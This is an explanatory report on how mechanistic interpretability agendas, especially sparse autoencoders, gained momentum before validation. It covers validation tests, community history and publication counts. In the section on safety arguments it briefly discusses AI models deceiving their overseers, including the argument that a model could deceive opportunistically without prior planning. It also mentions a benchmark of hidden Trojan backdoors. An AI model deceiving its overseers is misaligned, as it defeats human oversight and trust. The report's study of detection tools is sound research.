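# How interpretability research agendas gain and lose momentum before validation

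## The methods, and what it means to validate them

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems behind image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Engineers can build a working product without understanding these numbers, but many researchers want to understand them, often in the hope of making AI safer. Someone who could read a network's internal workings might notice signs of dangerous behaviour before it appeared. The branch of research that tries to reverse-engineer those workings is called mechanistic interpretability, as is the community that practises it.

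Much of the work falls into research agendas, shared programmes of questions and methods that many researchers pursue over several years. From late 2023, a leading agenda in mechanistic interpretability focused on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, described using an SAE to extract thousands of features from a small language model, most of which seemed to make sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from parallel work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with about thirty authors, called the family of techniques that includes SAEs the most popular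 of its type. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes, an older technique that takes much less compute, had done better than SAEs on the practical task they had chosen. The team, which had itself worked heavily on SAEs, speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

Researchers had been using linear probes for years before SAEs caught on. In principle, someone could have made the comparison a good deal earlier.

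### Looking inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector. As Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out, researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Working out what the activations mean is the difficult part.

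An early method for interpreting image classifiers was the saliency map, a picture showing which parts of an input most influenced the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how much the score for a class such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then displayed the size of each change as an image. They expected the brightest pixels to fall on the dog.

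A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a chosen property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They gave the example of a savannah photograph that may contain a lion. The raw pixel values hold that information, but a person reading a printout of them could not find the lion quickly. A linear probe, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the activations, measures how far a given layer has transformed the pixels into a form that makes the lion easy to detect.

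Neither tool explains how the network gets from pixels to lion. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed tracing circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, in *Zoom In* (2020). In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars. Its connections made sense, since wheels in the lower part of its field of view excite it, as do car windows in the upper part.

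Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. Another neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of twenty-five relations. Olah and colleagues suspected a cause when they followed the car detector into the next layer and found no single car neuron there. The network had spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs.

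The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, though researchers still dispute its scope. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. For example, features for cars and dogs can overlap because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same patch of a picture.

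### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the thing to look for is the list of directions. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, a list of *n* numbers, and **x̂** is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Each **d**ᵢ is a learned direction, also a list of *n* numbers. The number *z*ᵢ, which is zero or positive, is the strength of feature *i* on this input. The constant **b** is an offset. The number of features, *m*, is usually much larger than *n*. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, computes the strengths by multiplying **x** by a matrix of weights, adding an offset and setting negative results to zero.

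Training adjusts all of these quantities except **x** to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\;\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\Big)$$

The average is over all training activations. The first sum is the squared reconstruction error, which adds up the squared differences between **x** and **x̂** across the vector's *n* positions, indexed by *j*. The second sum is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features and is weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some later versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.

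Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail. One feature responds to DNA sequences and another to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the text on which its feature is active, and no single neuron in the layer is comparably selective for it.

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has in mind, while an SAE needs no labels and might find concepts nobody had thought to look for. But the SAE's loss doesn't depend on what the learned directions mean or on what the network later does with its activations. It is therefore an assumption that these directions match the features the network uses, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

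### Four kinds of test

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A description is a hypothesis until it has made good predictions about the network's behaviour, and they regret that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Their review lists several ways to validate a description. Researchers can use it to predict how strongly a component will respond to new inputs or what will happen when they remove it, to explain odd failures, or to build a handmade replacement part. They can also test the method on a toy network whose workings they already know, or use it to achieve an engineering goal. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard is achieving such a goal competitively against fair alternatives, on realistic tasks that weren't chosen to favour the method, and they found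 such evaluations relatively uncommon. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the review, also signed the DeepMind post, and Lee Sharkey had co-written the SAE paper with Huben and Cunningham, so some of the people who built up the agenda also helped catalogue its weak points.

For following how agendas rise and fall, it helps to sort the evidence into four kinds of test.

One way to validate an interpretability method is to check whether people find its results plausible. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score samples of neurons and SAE features for how well he could explain them, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They had no measure they trusted more than human judgement, and wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". The test's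 weakness is that people are good at finding explanations. Sharkey and colleagues note that even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, the inputs that most strongly activate it often suggest a plausible explanation.

**Passing a null control.** A null control repeats the analysis where the thing sought is known to be absent, typically in a network with random weights. In early work on probes, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% on a standard task of recognising handwritten digits. A probe's success at reading digits from a layer is therefore weak evidence that training put that information there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should run such controls routinely, but calls passing them a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well.

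*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each SAE feature with the word or word fragment that the feature's activity most strongly predicted, and accepted only strong associations. This rule rejected all 16 fake features in the experiment, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The study then removed the accepted features one at a time to test whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the labelled word. It did for 45% of the features that could be assessed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels therefore carried real information, but more than half of those assessed lacked support from the removal test, perhaps partly because the test was insensitive.

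**Beating a baseline on a downstream task.** Smith and colleagues define a downstream task as one that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. A baseline is a simpler or older method applied to the same task. Beating it means little unless someone has tried hard to make it perform well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several promising SAE results with simple methods that used no SAE. The informal write-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that good SAE results repeatedly misled the team at first, then disappeared once it found a strong baseline.

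To test whether a method can **recover a known ground truth**, researchers apply it to a system they built themselves and check whether it finds the answer they already know.

An edge detector, an image-processing routine that outlines the shapes in a picture, can pass one of these tests and fail others. Its outline of a bird looks plausible as an explanation of a classifier, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its output looked strikingly like the saliency maps of several published methods. But the edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, so it fails the null control: replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers doesn't change the output. It also can't help an engineer tell a sound fish classifier from one that has learned to look for the fingers of the person holding the fish, because it draws the same outline for both.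 It fails the ground-truth test too, since in a toy model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the influence of each input is its weight, and a procedure that ignores the weights cannot recover them.

### Why the right answer is usually missing

No one has a record of the internal mechanisms of a real language model, because training produced them and no programmer wrote them down. Smith and colleagues said it was so unclear how well SAEs worked partly because there is no list of "true" features to compare them with. They also doubted whether such a list exists even in principle. Bricken and colleagues had left open whether models are in some sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

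Researchers can build artificial cases by setting the weights of a small network by hand or compiling a simple program into weights. For SAEs, they can skip the network and generate fake activations from directions they chose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, mixed about 20 of them into each sample, and trained four types of SAE on the result. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type found 99.9%, so the results depend a good deal on how researchers construct the artificial data.

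*SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a larger and more realistic set of artificial activations of this kind. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses its model, with 16,384 known features, to check whether the scores researchers rely on for real models track true quality. However, these activations assume that the superposition picture is correct, which favours SAEs. Failure on them is therefore informative, but an SAE that succeeds may still fail on a real model if real models do not work that way.

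### Two ideas from statistics

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It grows with sample size, and a study with 20% power will miss a real effect of that size four times out of five.

Running many tests at once creates a multiple comparisons problem. At the usual 5% threshold, a hundred tests on pure noise will produce about five false positives unless researchers tighten the threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the problem in BERT, a language model, by giving it random weights and correlating many components of its activations with whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Some of the correlations are nominally significant, even though the network has learned nothing.

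### Investing first, testing later

Sharkey and colleagues attribute weak validation mainly to the time and mental labour it takes to validate a method. That must be part of the reason, since realistic tasks and strong baselines take months of work. It explains omitting the null control less well, because making a copy of a network with random weights takes very little work. Disagreement about standards probably mattered too. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that the field had no shared sense of how to evaluate its work, with some researchers wanting benchmarks and others user studies. In 2026 *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rated SAEs, probes and two other families of methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none met all three criteria.

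In this report, a method has momentum when people, papers, money and tools gather around it. Cost and unsettled standards do not explain why some methods gained momentum and others did not, or why the tests came when they did. The questions are what makes researchers invest in a method before anyone has validated it, what eventually makes them test it, and how long they keep relying on it if it fails.

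## How attention passed from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders: the documents

In 2018, researchers who wanted to explain an image classifier usually turned to saliency maps. By 2024, many people in interpretability were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. The papers, forum posts and laboratory web pages of those years show the order of the steps and the reasons people gave at the time. They are much less useful for explaining why SAE research grew. Over the same period, language models improved enormously, charities gave grants and laboratories hired, so a reader can't tell how many researchers came for the results and how many for other reasons.

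*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is the main history of the period. It traces how two communities came to study the same language models with similar methods and little contact. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published on language models before the newer community arrived, and parts of the paper read as a complaint, though they discussed it with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures in that community.

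### Saliency maps, attention maps and probes

In the late 2010s, "machine learning" mostly meant work on images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at one of the field's main conferences in 2020 cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main language-processing conferences. Interpretability, in turn, mostly meant saliency maps, which were attractive because they needed only a trained classifier and a picture, and anyone could look at the result. But from 2016 onwards, a series of critical papers, including one by Adebayo and colleagues on the random-weight test, damaged the credibility of saliency maps.

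Researchers who studied language had other tools, including attention maps. Attention is a component that lets a network draw on some words more than others as it processes a sentence, and an attention map shows how much weight each word gets. In 2019 some groups reported that attention patterns correlated with grammatical structure, and another found a causal link. Other papers that year described the limits of attention as an explanation of what a model does.

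Probing had a similar history. From 2016, language researchers used probes to find which linguistic properties each layer of a network holds, and many early papers found that lower layers encode local features of the text. Critics then pointed out that the studies lacked proper baselines. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. In response, researchers introduced control tasks and took account of how complex a probe must be to succeed.

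Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this as a healthy and growing field. Its first workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the language conferences, and the largest of those conferences gave interpretability its own track in 2020. Researchers in the field had also already learned that a probe's accuracy means little without a control, which was more important for what came later.

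### Circuits, first in images and then in language

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. He has since confirmed that he chose it to distinguish the work from saliency methods. The thread's evidence was a set of close case studies of neurons and the weights between them, such as one of a car detector. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this approach crucial and new within computer vision.

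Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned to language models. They now defined their aim as reverse engineering, which they compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their best-known early finding was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, it works with other components to find what followed an earlier A, so the model predicts B. This work explained how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas earlier work had described single heads with predictable behaviour.

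*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, described the problem that SAEs would later address. The team trained very small networks on artificial features and showed that superposition can arise when each feature is active only rarely. These toy experiments left open how much superposition there is in a real language model, but they gave other researchers a concrete problem and three ways to approach it. Researchers could build models without superposition, use dictionary learning (a family of methods that rewrite data as sums of a few items from a long list) to find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two.

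### A second community

The people who took up this work often came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many came because of arguments that language models pose an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI capabilities.

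Newcomers could get started quickly through online reading groups, a popular guide by Nanda, and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began in 2021 and became one of the main ways into interpretability for people without a machine learning background. However, many of the tutorials began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so a reader could finish one without hearing about the probing debate. For example, *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Setpal, 2024), a set of slides from two sessions held by a Purdue University student group in February 2024, goes from Anthropic's 2021 work on circuits straight to the SAE paper by Bricken and colleagues, which was then four months old.

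Many established language researchers did not know that this community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that these researchers were not interested because they were absent from the forums. Friction began when the newcomers started submitting papers to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the 2018 workshop, welcomed one 2023 paper as important work but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas remarked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these complaints from social media. The complaints are good evidence that people were annoyed, but weaker evidence of how often the newcomers overlooked earlier work.

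But the same criticism came from within the safety community. Stephen Casper's *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (February 2023) opened a series of twelve posts on whether interpretability was producing anything engineers could use. In the fifth, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper reported often hearing people advise junior researchers to start on projects without spending much time on the literature. One result, in Casper's view, was that the community had renamed an old problem. Since at least 2012, others had been studying how networks mix several concepts in the same neurons, under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper had already used "superposition" for the way word vectors combine several meanings. Casper granted that *Toy Models of Superposition* dealt with this earlier work much more thoroughly than previous papers had.

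Readers of the post disagreed about how much this mattered. One called the word "reinventing" far too strong and pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Another thought reinventing and reframing ideas is itself valuable. Casper replied that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of work on circuits.

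### The case for safety and the early doubts

Many people joined the field because of what interpretability might one day do. Nanda listed twenty ways it could help make AI safe, such as detecting deception in a model or predicting how future systems will behave. Perhaps the most ambitious hope was "enumerative safety", which Huben and colleagues called a dream of the field. Researchers would list every feature in a model, explain the model's computations in terms of those features, and so guarantee that it will not behave dangerously. SAEs have a special appeal for this purpose because they produce a list of features. Anthropic described mechanistic interpretability as one of its longest-term bets on safety. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) wrote that it could help prevent catastrophes, but warned that the same knowledge might make AI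 systems more capable or be used for harm.

None of these arguments depends on the methods already working. Someone who finds them convincing has a reason to invest before validation, and a disappointing result may not change their mind.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023), posted on the Alignment Forum in August, was the most sweeping early attack on the arguments for interpretability. Segerie argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. For instance, a laboratory would be far more likely to discover deception in a model by prompting it than by examining its circuits. Segerie also argued that inspecting a model before it deceived anyone might reveal nothing, because it could deceive its overseers when an opportunity came up without having planned to.

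Segerie thought enumerative safety was doomed for a different reason: danger is not a property of single features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting dangerous objects. Worrying abilities such as hacking or manipulation involve many features, and removing all of those features would make the model less useful. Researchers had also been automatically labelling neurons in vision models for some years, but this had not changed how anyone made those models more robust. In the post, published two months before the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Segerie was specifically sceptical of Anthropic's plan to use dictionary learning against superposition.

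Segerie admitted to overstating some claims to start a discussion, and relied mostly on argument, with few experiments. In the top-rated reply, Richard Ngo objected that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine in advance. That is a fair defence of exploratory research, but it doesn't help much with deciding when to give up on an agenda, since one can say the same of any agenda at any time.

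Safety researchers were also discussing the idea of testing interpretability tools on practical tasks with known solutions several months before SAEs took off. Filan (2023) interviewed Casper for a podcast in May, and the two discussed how anyone would know whether interpretability was making real progress. Casper had helped develop a benchmark in which researchers hide "Trojan horses" inside a network and see whether interpretability tools can find them.

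### Autumn 2023: two papers on SAEs

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic tried all three of the approaches it had proposed. Bricken and colleagues report that the first one failed. They trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, which eliminated superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely tokens (words or word fragments) comes next, where each token has its own cue in the text. If the neuron fires only for cue A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three, which gives an average prediction loss of

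$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The ambiguous neuron predicts better, so training favours it.

The team then tried the standard methods of dictionary learning, found that they overfitted, and settled on the SAE, which could handle billions of data points. It was also a fairly weak algorithm, which they saw as an advantage because a stronger one might find patterns in the activations that the network itself cannot use. They credit the idea to Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had already applied SAEs to a small language model and posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum. That report also prompted the work by Huben and colleagues, who posted their paper in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's.

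Huben and colleagues relied mainly on automated scoring. GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The team compared SAE features with the model's own dimensions, random directions, and directions found by two long-established statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers of a small six-layer model, the SAE features scored far higher than the rest. By the fifth layer they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than any of the alternatives. Scores also varied a good deal between individual features, with the first five in one layer ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

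The researchers also ran a causal test. They gave the model a sentence in which Alice gives something to Bob, then edited its activations to make it predict a different recipient, such as Vanessa. They needed to change fewer SAE features than PCA components to get the same effect. But the SAE lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

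Bricken and colleagues had more resources and a simpler model, with a single layer. They mainly compared features with neurons. One of the authors scored 412 samples of activity from 162 features and neurons. The team drew examples from the whole range of activity because it thought its earlier work had concentrated too much on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, where many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning. The SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Artificially switching on a feature changed the model's text in the expected way, and a second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature for Arabic script.

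The researchers also ran a null control, in which they shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. This was more checking than many interpretability papers included, but the conclusion rested on the team's impression, and they invited readers to look through the features and judge for themselves.

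The two papers made a reasonable case that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, at least in small models, and that some of these features affect what the model does. But neither paper compared an SAE with a probe on a practical task, as an engineer deciding whether to use an SAE would want. Unfamiliarity with the probing literature may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. Huben and colleagues did compare SAEs with other methods, but naturally chose ones that, like SAEs, need no labels.

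Both papers were easy to build on. Huben and colleagues published their code and worked on openly available models, and a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Their project depended on MATS, two grants, and donated computing time and model credits, so it showed that people outside the big laboratories could do this kind of work. Bricken and colleagues added advice on training and a website where anyone could browse the features from 90 training runs. A newcomer could train an SAE in an afternoon and would probably find something interesting in it.

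When Anthropic announced its paper, it claimed that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". The paper was more cautious, but it was also optimistic about scale. It estimated that an SAE for one layer of a large model might need about 20 billion parameters, and said that the leading AI companies are good at hard engineering problems of this kind.

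### 2024: larger models and better SAEs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product, in under eight months. This answered a major worry that the method would not work on large models. Some of the features they found related to deception, dangerous content and security holes in computer code, though they warned readers not to make too much of this, since a model can represent lying without telling lies. For a short time the public could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model in which Anthropic had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader praised the work but worried that such feature names give a false sense of security. According to these notes, the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time that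 the bridge feature is active.

In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released trained SAEs for every layer of one of Meta's Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind released hundreds for its own open models as Gemma Scope. A student could now download an SAE and look at its features without training one first. Researchers later used SAEs for quite different purposes, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses them to filter training data and build search systems.

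Much of the research in 2024 went into improving the SAE itself. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) noticed that the usual sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. Their version has one part that decides which features are active and another that estimates their strength, with the penalty applied only to the first. It reconstructed activations about as well as the older design with half as many active features. The baseline was the older SAE, so the result doesn't show whether either design is better than a different method. The researchers and their colleagues also rated 342 features without knowing which design they came from, and found the two designs similarly interpretable. They explained that they used such ratings because nobody agreed on how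 to measure whether an SAE's features are useful for downstream tasks, and human judgement seemed a plausible substitute.

Work on improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can continue while the question of what they are good for stays open, because sparsity and reconstruction error are easy to measure. A researcher can propose a change to the SAE, show that these measures improve, and publish.

Still, informal publication had advantages. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a collection of short reports, modelled on Anthropic's monthly updates. The team's two main goals were to apply SAEs to larger models and to understand them better. It had tested a training trick that Anthropic proposed in January, found that it did worse than the existing technique, and worked out a change that made it competitive. A journal would hardly have published that exchange within a few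 months, and might not have printed a negative result about a training trick at all. Both laboratories made clear that such posts were preliminary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat the August results like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting. The same issue included work on how to evaluate the interpretability of SAE features.

The DeepMind collection also describes the team's search for better tests. The team tried to train SAEs on networks compiled from simple programs, but ran into various difficulties. It then tried the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which was too simple to teach it much about language models. Building steering vectors from SAE features improved performance in some cases, but the team struggled to get an improvement in others.

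Despite their complaints, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the field popular and bringing energy and opportunities that nobody should take for granted. They also suggest that older researchers began to call their own work "mechanistic" because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and the new community had money. This is informed observation, which they don't support with measurements. Anthropic's interpretability team alone hired ten people in 2023, according to Anthropic (2024). Saphra and Wiegreffe also thought that the safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that some of the generous resources could then disappear.

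## Papers, people and money: what the counts show

In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, a forum discussion of developments since September 2023, Neel Nanda called SAEs "a really big deal" in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda was well placed to know, but ran a team that worked on SAEs, which may have made them seem bigger than they did to others. Counts of papers, researchers and money offer a partial check. No reliable yearly count of SAE papers seems to exist, so most of the evidence concerns either mechanistic interpretability as a whole or lists compiled for other purposes.

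### Papers at the main conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analyses 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to pick out key phrases from each paper's title and, where available, its authors' keywords, and to merge different wordings of the same topic. They then counted the papers on each topic in each year.

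Many topics stayed marginal for years and then surged at several conferences within one to three years. Papers with a key phrase containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, but reached 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from about 128 to 2,101 over the same three years. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, increased more steadily, from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

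The conferences published 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase in the last year. They also grew overall, from 14,399 papers in 2024 to 19,800 in 2025, so mechanistic interpretability's share of all papers rose about 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%. That is fast, but eight of the ten rising topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight grew faster, including video generation and AI agents. A good explanation of the surge in interpretability therefore can't rely only on causes specific to interpretability. Conferences also publish papers months after researchers write them, so many of the 100 papers probably reflect choices made before Google DeepMind reported its negative results on SAEs in March 2025.

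These numbers depend heavily on which keywords are counted. The exact topic label "large language models" covers about 1,296 papers in 2025, roughly a third of the number with any key phrase containing "language model". A paper about SAEs might similarly be missing from the 100 if it used other keywords. Khanbayov and Kurban also left out workshops, where new topics often appear first.

They then asked whether anyone could have seen the surges coming. Their early-warning signature flags a topic that meets four conditions: it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years, it grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, it appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and it had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year. They applied these rules to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones had at least tripled at their peak in 2023–2025. Thirty had. The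 signature had flagged 71 topics, including 19 of those thirty:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{19}{71}\approx 27\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{19}{30}\approx 63\%,\qquad \text{base rate}=\frac{30}{223}\approx 13.5\%$$

A flagged topic was twice as likely to triple as a topic chosen at random, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged topics did not triple. Federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices, was growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off. Interpretability as a whole grew 4.4-fold but was not flagged, because it had been around too long to count as new. These results may slightly overstate how well the flags predict growth. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after looking at past surges, including the rise of large language models, which happened mostly during the test period.

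Mechanistic interpretability met all four conditions in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest it could reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027, but flagged topics stalled often enough that it would be unwise to count on this.

### What the databases miss

For *Unboxing the Black Box*, their survey of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 publications from 2024.

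Most of the gap between 23 and 100 comes from comparing different years. For 2023 the two counts are 9 and 13, and for 2024 they are 23 and 27. This agreement is probably partly luck, since the two searches cover different venues and use different rules. Both totals could still be far from complete. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that many researchers do relevant work without using the term, and that some methods, such as probing, are older than the term. Broader searches returned too many irrelevant papers. In the medical database PubMed, most of the results concerned mechanisms in medicine, such as the growth of brain tumours. Even the Web of Science results were inconsistent: a search in April 2025 found 24 papers in total, but the three yearly figures add up to 35.

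More seriously, these databases don't index work on blogs and forums. A search can miss the 2023 SAE paper that did most to start the surge, because Anthropic published it on its own website. It can also miss the blog post announcing DeepMind's negative results, which did most to question the surge.

The closest thing to a count of SAE papers comes from a list that also includes blog and forum posts. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an Arb Research project, collected over 3,000 links from the year to November 2025 and sorted about 800 into research agendas. It lists 44 under "sparse coding", which mostly means SAEs. That is the most under any interpretability heading, and about a fifth of the roughly 200 listings in the interpretability section.

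The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) has 17 listings in the corresponding entry, compared with 44 in the later review. The whole review also grew, from about 300 links to about 800, partly because the team looked harder. SAEs accounted for between 5% and 6% of the links in both years. The lists support the claim that SAEs were the most popular single line of interpretability research in AI safety, but they don't show that SAEs' share of the work was growing.

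Some of the 44 listed papers also cast doubt on SAEs. They include the critical paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and another reporting that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The number of SAE papers would therefore rise even if many of the new ones refuted earlier work.

The lists also contain mistakes. A reader commented on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that a language model seemed to have invented three titles in an entry unrelated to interpretability, although the links led to real work. Such errors wouldn't change a count of links, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between counts.

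### How many researchers?

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Its own team had 17 people, about a third of the field as Anthropic defined it. Of all the counts, this is the clearest evidence of concentration, though it concerns employers, not methods. When a field has so few positions, a decision by a few managers can look like a trend across the field.

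At the end of 2024, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put the number of people in mechanistic interpretability at over 100. The field may have doubled in the eight months since an earlier estimate, but more likely the two estimates are based on different definitions of the field. The 2024 and 2025 reviews count full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one. For SAEs, the estimate was 10–50 in 2024 and 50–100 in 2025, which allows for anything from no growth (50 in both years) to a tenfold increase (from 10 to 100). The teams spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and they changed the categories between the two reviews.

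The 2025 estimates for the larger interpretability agendas are as follows:

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (mostly SAEs) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 20–100 | 15 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 19 |

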